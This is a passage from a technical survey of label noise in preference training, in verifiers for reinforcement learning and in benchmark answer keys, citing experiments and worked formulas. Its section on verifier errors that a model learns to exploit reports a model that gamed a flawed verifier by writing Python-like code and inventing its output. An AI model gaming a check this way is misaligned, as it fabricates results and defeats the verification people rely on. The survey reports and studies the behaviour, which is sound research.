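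In a further test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. Wu's explanation is that the models learn mostly from small-margin pairs. Reversing the label of a large-margin pair produces a very large gradient, so the result is surprising and needs to be repeated on other data.

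### The conservative and unbiased losses

If annotators reverse a known share ε of the preferences at random, a developer can adjust the loss to account for this. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two ways to do so, both of which work for reward models as well as for DPO. Let p be the model's probability for the recorded preference. Then the ordinary loss is −ln p, and the loss for the opposite preference is −ln(1 − p).

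The conservative loss, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages the two:

conservative loss = (1 − ε)(−ln p) + ε(−ln(1 − p))

This is label smoothing. Its value is never below that of the forward-corrected loss for the same flip rate.

The unbiased loss starts from a requirement. Its average over right and reversed labels must equal the ordinary loss on the right label. Writing U for the loss on a correctly recorded pair and V for the loss on the same pair reversed, and now using p for the probability of the truly better response, this gives two equations:

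(1 − ε)U + εV = −ln p

εU + (1 − ε)V = −ln(1 − p)

Solving them gives

U = [(1 − ε)(−ln p) − ε(−ln(1 − p))] / (1 − 2ε)

The formula is the backward correction described earlier, with a transition matrix in which both error rates are ε. Apart from the division, it differs from the conservative loss only in the minus sign. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the better response a probability of 0.9:

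| | Ordinary | Conservative | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the label is right | 0.11 | 0.54 | −0.63 |
| Loss if the label is reversed | 2.30 | 1.86 | 3.03 |
| Average with 20% reversed | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

Only the unbiased loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on correct labels. The conservative and unbiased losses also produce different models. If 90% of error-free votes favour a response, 20% random flips reduce its recorded share to 74%. With enough data, ordinary training gives a probability of 0.74, the conservative loss 0.64 and the unbiased loss 0.90. The conservative loss discourages memorising, but it makes the model even less certain than the flips alone do. The unbiased loss recovers the true probability but encourages memorising, as backward correction does in general.

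Both losses still require more data as more labels are wrong. Im and Li find that the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for ordinary two-class labels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, compared the losses on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights. GPT-5 judged how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model before DPO:

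| Loss used in DPO | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Conservative | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| Unbiased | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

The unbiased loss helped a great deal, but the conservative one hardly helped. When the same researchers trained separate reward models with these losses, neither made much difference to the Llama model's average result. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on another dataset without added flips, and the unbiased loss did worse than ordinary DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 37.3%, against 40.8% for DPO. A correction for random flips can easily do harm if the assumed flip rate is wrong or the errors are not random.

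### Noise that differs between pairs

Annotators are more likely to reverse a close pair than an obvious one, so a single flip rate fits the data badly. One remedy is to ask annotators how strong each preference is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that some developers turn the answers into probabilities, perhaps 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for the weakest preference. This amounts to a conservative loss with a different ε for each pair. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by hand, and propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data.

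Wang and colleagues use one setting for all pairs, but choose it to cover the noisiest. Their loss is

loss = −ln [(e^margin + a) / (e^margin + 1)], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

Apart from a constant, this is forward correction for two classes. When the model strongly contradicts a label, the gradient is close to zero, so that label has little influence on training. They prove that the best model stays the same if ε is set too high, even when the true flip rate varies between pairs. The proof assumes that every pair has one certain answer. If 75% of people honestly prefer one response and a developer sets ε to 0.4, the loss pushes the model towards predicting that 100% prefer it.

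RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, estimates the probability that each label is right, much as the Dawid-Skene procedure does. Suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time and the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.2. The label is then right with probability

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

If the model's probability is only 0.02, the result is 0.16, and training mostly favours the opposite order. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, RE-PO raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. But like Dawid-Skene, RE-PO treats an annotator with unusual tastes as unreliable, and taste accounts for much of the disagreement in that dataset. An automatic judge measured the win rate, so the increase doesn't show that the model serves those annotators better.

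SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues designed for item-dependent noise, compares labels with the model's predictions for similar texts. It matches the two so that their total difference is as small as possible, leaves a fixed share of labels unmatched, and excludes those labels from training. In tests with added errors, it reduced the mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063 and on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.089 to 0.057. The best earlier methods had reached 0.066 and 0.062. These tests used ratings of single responses, converted to two classes, so they provide little evidence about pairs. The method works best when the unmatched share is close to the noise rate, which the developer has to estimate.

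Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapted co-teaching to two reward models, both trained on preference pairs ordered from easy to hard. With 40% of HH-RLHF's labels flipped, the method raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench, from 64.4% to 74.4%. However, the added flips were random, and co-teaching handles random errors better than errors with a pattern.

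### Do difficult pairs harm DPO?

Methods that discard high-loss pairs remove difficult ones along with mislabelled ones. Chengqian Gao and colleagues argued in 2025 that this can be an advantage, because difficult examples can also harm training. Their method, Selective DPO, uses validation loss to filter out pairs that are too hard for the model, whether or not the labels are right.

The closest experiment in *Two Minds Better Than One* trained reward models on different halves of the data and used each to train an assistant. One half had low losses throughout training, another had high losses, and a third had losses that fluctuated, including many pairs that people also found hard to tell apart. GPT-4 compared the assistants' responses with reference responses:

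| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| All | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| High loss | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Fluctuating loss | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

The low-loss half gave better results than the full dataset. This suggests the other pairs did harm, but it doesn't show whether the cause was difficulty or wrong labels. The assistants also learned from reward models rather than through DPO.

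Im and Li tested DPO by flipping labels in two sets of statements about how an AI system might behave. Llama 3.1 8B's representations separated the two classes much more clearly in one set than in the other, and accuracy began to fall at a higher flip rate on the well-separated set. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets better and was more robust to the flipped labels. Difficult pairs thus make DPO more vulnerable to wrong labels, but the experiment doesn't show that they do harm when their labels are right. Researchers could test that directly by having careful annotators relabel the difficult pairs, setting aside those on which people still disagree, and running DPO with and without the rest.

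## Wrong answer keys and faulty checkers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key, so no one has to judge which of two responses is better. For programming tasks, unit tests replace the key. Each test runs the program on an example input and checks the output.

Fine-tuning on a wrong label trains the model to produce that label, whereas reinforcement learning uses the answer key only to determine which of the model's own attempts become more likely. The effect of a wrong key therefore depends on what the model answers.

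### One group of four answers

As explained earlier, GRPO turns rewards into advantages by comparing each attempt with the rest of its group. Suppose a model attempts the earlier pizza problem four times and answers "48", "48 slices", "24" and "32". The right answer is 48. The advantages depend on the key and the verifier:

| | "48" | "48 slices" | "24" | "32" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key, sound verifier | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
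| Key wrongly gives 24 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Key wrongly gives 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct key, verifier rejects units | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If the key is 24, training reinforces the mistake of counting only one pizza of each size. If the key is 46, no attempt matches it, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the verifier that rejects units, the model learns to leave them out, which needn't make it worse at arithmetic.

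Two other parts of the method affect the results below. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, often to within about 20% of its previous value. Some developers also add a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### Wrong keys, faulty verifiers and persistence

A faulty verifier can make the same mistake on thousands of questions, while a wrong key affects only one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based maths verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14% of correct ones on average, mostly because of notation or formatting. Unit tests more often accept wrong programs, because they check only a few inputs. Language models used as verifiers also tend to accept too much, and some have accepted a response that was just a colon.

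Both kinds of error usually persist. A key that wrongly gives 24 will do so every time the question comes up, and a verifier that can't parse "48 slices" will always reject it. Many experiments instead flip rewards at random each time a question comes up, so the same question may have a correct reward in one epoch and a flipped one in the next.

### Training on wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model with 7 billion weights, using deliberately bad rewards and, for comparison, rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, 21.4 with random rewards, and 13.8 with rewards for any answer in the required format. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from the bad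 rewards or got worse.

Zhu and Kang (2026) objected in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many of the answers labelled wrong were correct. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, and a program had labelled them wrong because they differed from the key. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and sometimes the program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

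They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a symbolic checker and a second language model to find matches. This removed 16.4% of the examples and left 12,769. They found no mistakes by the second model in a final sample of 100. Some of the removed answers may have been wrong, but removing them only makes the dataset smaller.

A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored lower than one trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition and 8.5 on the AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training.

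The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over five benchmarks. Even with every key wrong, the model kept the gain from learning the format, which is large for this model. But the wrongly classed answers may not account for the whole disagreement. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, wrong answers beat the format reward by about ten points, which is a lot to attribute to 16% of the examples. Differences in training could also have contributed.

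Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made, using text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query. They checked 600 training examples from the dataset BIRD and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion weights were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original labels than on the corrected ones. The test labels were corrected too, so the models trained on corrected data weren't marked wrong for avoiding the original mistakes. One possible reason the loss wasn't larger is that the verifier compares the results of two queries rather than their text, and a faulty query can still return the right rows.

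### Errors drawn afresh

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more favourable conclusion from programming experiments. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests and 16 attempts per problem. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to flip every test result for all 16 attempts. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, with a deduction for responses without a code block. Without noise, it was 89.0 late in training.

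| Chance of a flip | Change in score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The intervals are wide because each row comes from only three to six training runs. At 20% noise, the data are compatible with a loss of nearly three points. The interval at 50% includes impossible values because the runs differed so much. The intervals cover only variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so uncertainty about new problems is larger.

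Flipping a whole group does limited damage for a reason that takes two lines of algebra. If an attempt has a reward of r and the group's average is m, a flip changes these to 1 − r and 1 − m. The attempt's distance from the average becomes

(1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m)

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A becomes −A. If flips happen with probability p, then

expected advantage = (1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

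Random flips shrink the differences between classifiers by this same factor. At 20% noise, an advantage of 1 averages 0.6 over many encounters, and the average keeps the right sign as long as the noise rate p is below one half. The result holds for a fixed group of attempts that all contain code. Clipping and the optimiser also affect the size of each step, so training doesn't necessarily run at 60% of its normal speed. The deduction for missing code was never flipped, so even at 50% noise the model could learn to present its answer properly.

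Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of distributing the errors, all at a rate of 10%. These are the scores at the end of training:

| What each flip affects | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All tests, all attempts in the group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test, all attempts in the group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests, one attempt | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test, one attempt | 85.2 | 86.4 |

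Errors that affected the whole group did less harm, although several of these figures come from one or two runs. This is probably because separate errors create false differences in reward between attempts. If all 16 attempts are right, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the flip has no effect. If each attempt has its own 10% chance of a flip, there is an 81% chance that at least one right attempt gets a lower reward than the others. If only one attempt is rejected, its advantage is −3.87. Such errors cancel out on average, but they make each update less reliable.

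Errors from real verifiers did more harm. When a language model with 30 billion weights judged whether the programs would pass the tests, Qwen3 8B finished with a score of 86.9. With a judge of 4 billion weights, its score peaked at 70.4 and fell to 65.2, even as the judge's scores for its programs rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one also accepted more incorrect ones. Each judge was used in only one run and evaluated programs from a different model, so the comparison can't isolate which errors caused the harm.

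### The threshold between learning and unlearning

A verifier can make its two kinds of error at different rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on the difference between them:

J = TPR − FPR

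On average, a right answer receives a reward equal to the TPR and a wrong answer receives one equal to the FPR. Under GRPO, the expected advantage of right answers is therefore higher by J/σ, where J is TPR − FPR and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Right answers become more common if J is positive, and wrong answers come to dominate if J is negative. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. When rewards are flipped at a rate of p, the TPR is 1 − p and the FPR is p, so J equals 1 − 2p.

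Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with errors drawn independently for each attempt. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After two epochs, the results were:

| J | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
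| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

In their mathematical model, noise slows learning without changing where it ends ("rate, not fate"). The experiment supports the threshold but not yet the claim about the endpoint, because the noisy runs were still well behind when training stopped. That claim also holds only for training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, learning stops where the rewards balance the penalty for moving away from the original model. A smaller J weakens the rewards, so longer training can't fully make up for the noise.

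### Why a wrong key is worse than a coin toss

The threshold helps reconcile the two sides if J is calculated for each question. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the TPR is zero. If some of the model's wrong answers match the key, the FPR is above zero and J is negative.

Wrong answer keys favour the same mistakes every time a question recurs. The average J does not capture this, so it can make wrong keys look less harmful than random errors. Suppose a fifth of the keys are wrong, and a tenth of the model's wrong answers to those questions match them. The average TPR is then 0.80 and the average FPR is about 0.02, which gives J = 0.78. Flipping 20% of rewards at random each time an answer is graded gives a lower J of 0.60, but J is the same on every question and the errors cancel out as questions recur.

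Zhu and Kang mostly measured different things from Plesner and colleagues. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were especially easy for the model to match because it had written them. The model earned 149% more reward while training on wrong answer keys than while training on correct ones. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not represent persistent errors.

Correct keys on other questions can compensate for wrong ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B on 800 maths problems. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate on questions with wrong keys as well as on those with correct keys, presumably because the same skills help with both. Later the questions with wrong keys fell behind. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, where the untrained model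 scored 24.8%:

| Wrong keys | Answers the model never gives | Answers the model does give |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Keys that matched the model's mistakes were always worse, but by less than two points in the middle of the range. At 90%, they left the model below its starting point. The program chose these keys from the model's current wrong answers to make sure the model could match them, so, unlike a real wrong key, they changed as the model changed.

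### Errors that a model learns to exploit

A verifier's errors can also depend on how an answer is written. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal sums and added one flaw at a time to a perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected right answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as models trained with the perfect verifier. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", learning stalled early. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

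When the magic word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect verifier. The model had learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output. Few responses contained the word at first, so the initial FPR was low and J was close to 1. But the verifier rewarded every response that contained the word, and rewarded others only if they were correct. Training made the word more common until the verifier accepted nearly every response and J fell to about zero. A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor measure of flaws that the model can learn to exploit.

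### What the distinction leaves unexplained

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points when trained with random rewards. Persistence doesn't explain this gain, because with J at zero the model should not have improved.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which can strengthen habits from pretraining even when rewards carry no information. For example, a 20% limit on how much an update can change a token's probability never stops a token at 0.9 from becoming more likely, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. It does limit how far an update can lower that probability. Updates from random rewards would then favour what the model already tends to do, which in this model included reasoning in the style of computer code, a habit associated with right answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's output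 less varied.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes these results to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes random rewards as switching the model from reasoning to recall. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection to claims of improved reasoning, that training should at least beat what the original model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt. These explanations can all be partly true, and each makes MATH-500 results from Qwen2.5-Math-7B weak evidence about noise.

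Models also differ in ways that J doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for whole questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. In an experiment by Omar El Mansouri and colleagues, flipping rewards independently lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That experiment used a KL penalty and no clipping, which may account for part of the drop.

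### Remedies and their tests

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct each reward r so that it is right on average:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted answer counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. This is backward correction again, and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) builds on it to train agents with an unreliable judge. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any such rescaling, so the correction has to come after that step.

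Gupta and Joshi report that a forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% with a verifier that rejected right answers in certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Zhu and Kang tested the same method on a dataset where 50% of the answer keys were wrong, and it didn't help even when given the true error rate. Four other variants of GRPO also scored at least three points lower than a model trained on correct keys. A correction based on average error rates can't help much when J is negative on half the questions and positive on the rest.

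These corrections also tend to assume that errors are independent. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in the same group, based on nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers. At that correlation, eight answers provide about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from differences in question difficulty rather than from shared formats.

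A better verifier can reduce the errors directly. TinyV, which Zhangchen Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a small language model to recheck an answer only when the rules reject it. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step. A more accurate verifier doesn't always improve the trained model much, though. Another verifier classified answers far more accurately than the standard rules but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

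For wrong keys, Yang and colleagues propose Online Label Refinement. It replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and has also been the most common one over training so far. With half the keys wrong, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong keys were answers the model never gave, and from 35.5% to 41.9% when they were answers it did give. More than 90% of the replacement answers were right. With 90% of the keys wrong, the gains were 1.2 and 3.4 points respectively. The method depends on the right answer eventually becoming the most common, so it could do harm on questions where the model settles on the same mistake.

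Small-loss selection, which works for some classifiers, did badly in the same experiments. It lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% when half the answer keys matched the model's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a small loss often means that all the attempts at a question earned the same reward, so the method selects questions the model learns nothing from.

Errors that a model exploits are harder to remove, because they look like success. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct ones. They add audits that check whether some answers are really correct, and use the results to discourage the errors that the verifier accepts. In their experiments, one of which used a language model, auditing only some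 of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses. Much more checking may be needed in some cases. When Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed verifier with a perfect one, using the perfect one for one step in ten delayed learning where it had previously plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it for one step in two.

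## How far a measured accuracy can be trusted

If a test's answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 94% on the same test must have made some mistakes, because it can only have got the extra four points by matching wrong answers in the key.

On a test with two possible labels, Angluin and Laird's formula for disagreements can be turned into one for matches, in which the model and the key are both right or both wrong. If the model has a true accuracy of a, and the noise rate η has nothing to do with the model's own mistakes, then

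measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% should score 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% should score 82%. The better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from five points to four. The relative gap in error rates shrinks more, because the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes but its measured error rate is only 29% higher (18% against 14%).

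If the questions are open-ended, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong key. The last term of the formula is then close to zero, and the two models score about 85.5% and 81%.

A developer who knows the noise rate of a two-label test can work backwards:

a = (measured accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η)

The result is sensitive to η, though. A measured accuracy of 86% implies a true accuracy of 95% if 10% of the keys are wrong, but 93% if 8% are wrong and 97% if 12% are.

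### Models that repeat the key's mistakes

These formulas fail if a model learned from labels with the same errors as the test. Suppose a two-label test has 900 items with correct keys and 100 with wrong ones. Models A and B do equally well on the 900, but A trained on labels from the same annotators and has picked up their habits:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 900 correct keys | 855 | 855 |
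| Matches with the 100 wrong keys | 80 | 5 |
| Measured accuracy | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| True accuracy | 87.5% | 95.0% |

Model A scores six points above its true accuracy and outscores the more accurate model. On a two-label test, a model's score exceeds its true accuracy whenever it matches more than half of the incorrect labels in the answer key.

Such reversals do happen. When Nahum and colleagues corrected their test labels, GPT-4 overtook a DeBERTa model that had trained on the original ones.

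### Errors in ordinary test sets

In 2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The estimates for the three text collections were 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for the Stanford film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon reviews. The others ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches.

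The study counted a label flagged by confident learning as an error if fewer than three of five crowd workers agreed with it. By that rule, 725 film reviews had wrong labels, but a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of them, or 0.7% of the test set. The other 552 had no majority, so many may be disputed rather than wrong. But the count must also miss some errors, because the workers checked only flagged labels.

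Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on the two image sets where the study compared them. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. The researchers then varied the proportion of these pictures in the test set. On ImageNet, increasing it by 6% was enough for a small network, ResNet-18, to outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

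Aryo Gema and colleagues later rechecked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects for language models, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.49% of the questions contained errors. If all of those questions had wrong answer keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, and comparing two models that scored higher would partly measure which one reproduced more of the errors.

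In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues proposed "platinum benchmarks", which they curated to contain as little label noise as possible. Very accurate models need such benchmarks because label errors can otherwise account for most of their measured failures. Suppose a model gets 1% of correctly labeled questions wrong. If 6.5% of the labels are wrong and the model never matches them, it fails 7.4% of the test, and only about one failure in eight is the model's own mistake. If only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, about nine failures in ten are the model's own mistakes.

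### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, developers often build a harder one by keeping only the questions that chosen models still get wrong. This method, called a failure screen, removes a much larger share of sound questions than of faulty ones, because a faulty question's answer key marks a correct answer as wrong.

A pool of 1,000 candidate questions might include 30 (3%) with wrong answer keys. If a screen drops questions where the models' answers match the key, and keeps 5% of the sound questions and 90% of the faulty ones, about 49 sound and 27 faulty questions remain, so 36% of the new benchmark is faulty. If the models are better and only 1% of the sound questions survive, about ten remain, and the faulty share rises to 74%. With perfect models, every surviving question would be faulty.

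In general,

faulty share after screening = faulty share before × (share of faulty items kept / share of all items kept)

Guo measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), using images rather than text. People had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could apply any screen and count the wrong labels among the images it kept. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one network misclassified, and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 networks misclassified. Each time a screen halved the number of images kept, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

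Only 11% of the pictures that all 66 networks failed were suitable for a hard benchmark, with a correct label and a single labelled object that no network recognised. Most of the other correctly labelled pictures in this group showed several objects. Guo also ranked the pictures by the networks' average confidence in the recorded label, a standard way to find errors. Among the same number of pictures with the lowest confidence, 58% had wrong labels, slightly fewer than among those that every network failed. Selecting pictures that every network fails therefore finds wrong labels about as well as a standard error detector, but a benchmark builder who selects this way keeps the mislabelled pictures in the benchmark.

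These figures imply that the strictest screen kept only about a fifth of the wrong labels, far fewer than the 90% in the example above, because at least one of the 66 networks often matched the wrong label. But it kept less than 2% of the correct labels, and the ratio between the two shares is what matters.

The exceptions in the study suggest that having people check the examples that pass a screen can keep wrong labels down. The builders of ImageNet-A had people select clear pictures after the screen, and Guo's audit found about 10% wrong labels in the released version, no more than in ImageNet itself. A set of picture questions that people wrote to fool models had fewer disputed answers than an ordinary set (10.5% against 19.2%), perhaps because its builders removed invalid questions. Checking makes a benchmark smaller, but the benchmark can still be hard. Of 5,735 pictures that at least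 50 networks got wrong, both relabelings confirmed that 444 showed only the object in their label, and other models reached just 44% accuracy on those.

Guo's companion study of the answer keys of text benchmarks was still in preparation in November 2026, so the evidence on text is less direct. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, and another has a garbled correct option. No clinician has reviewed the 107, so the number with real faults is unknown.

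### Filters that depend on particular models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) connects screening with disputed labels in text. Phang, Chen and colleagues applied AFLite, the filter that Le Bras and colleagues had used on training data, to the validation sets of two NLI datasets and two sets of common-sense questions, repeating the process with representations from 18 language models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

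Five people labelled each NLI item. The stronger the model used to filter the items, the less the annotators agreed on those that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the remaining items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any of these cases, which model came first depended on a small group of contentious items.

The rankings also varied with the choice of filter. Part of this is chance, since all the models scored between 35% and 45% on the hardest NLI sets and a few items could change the order. But nearly every model fell in the ranking, often by several places, when it was built on the same pretrained model that the filter used.

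Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why helping to screen a benchmark's questions puts a model at a disadvantage. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question if fewer than half of a panel of four models answer it correctly. If exactly one of the other three gets it right, the benchmark keeps the question if the fourth model gets it wrong and drops it if the fourth gets it right. A model's vote can therefore remove questions it gets right but never questions it gets wrong, and Li proves that replacing the model on the panel with an outside model would never lower the replaced model's score. The proof applies when the benchmark scores the same answers used for screening.

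How much this changes a ranking depends on which models are ranked. Li examined the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, a harder version whose builders used such a panel. The unusual changes in ranking were mainly among models that scored close to chance and models derived from Llama 2, the family that had half of the panel's votes. Li could not establish any reversal among the panel's own models and those not derived from them.

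### Humanity's Last Exam after correction

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts and screened for ones that models failed. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question and answer, with models attempting each question eight times as a cross-check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and a final review approved 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because the right specialists were unavailable or the question depends on unstated assumptions.

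Most models gained between 7 and 10 percentage points on the text questions. The right half of the table covers only questions where the experts had changed the problem or the answer:

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
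| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The order of the models stayed the same on the full set. The gains there are about a quarter of those on the revised questions, as expected if revised questions make up about a quarter of the test and the rest is unchanged. The full set therefore probably still includes the uncertain questions, so the corrected scores may also be too low.

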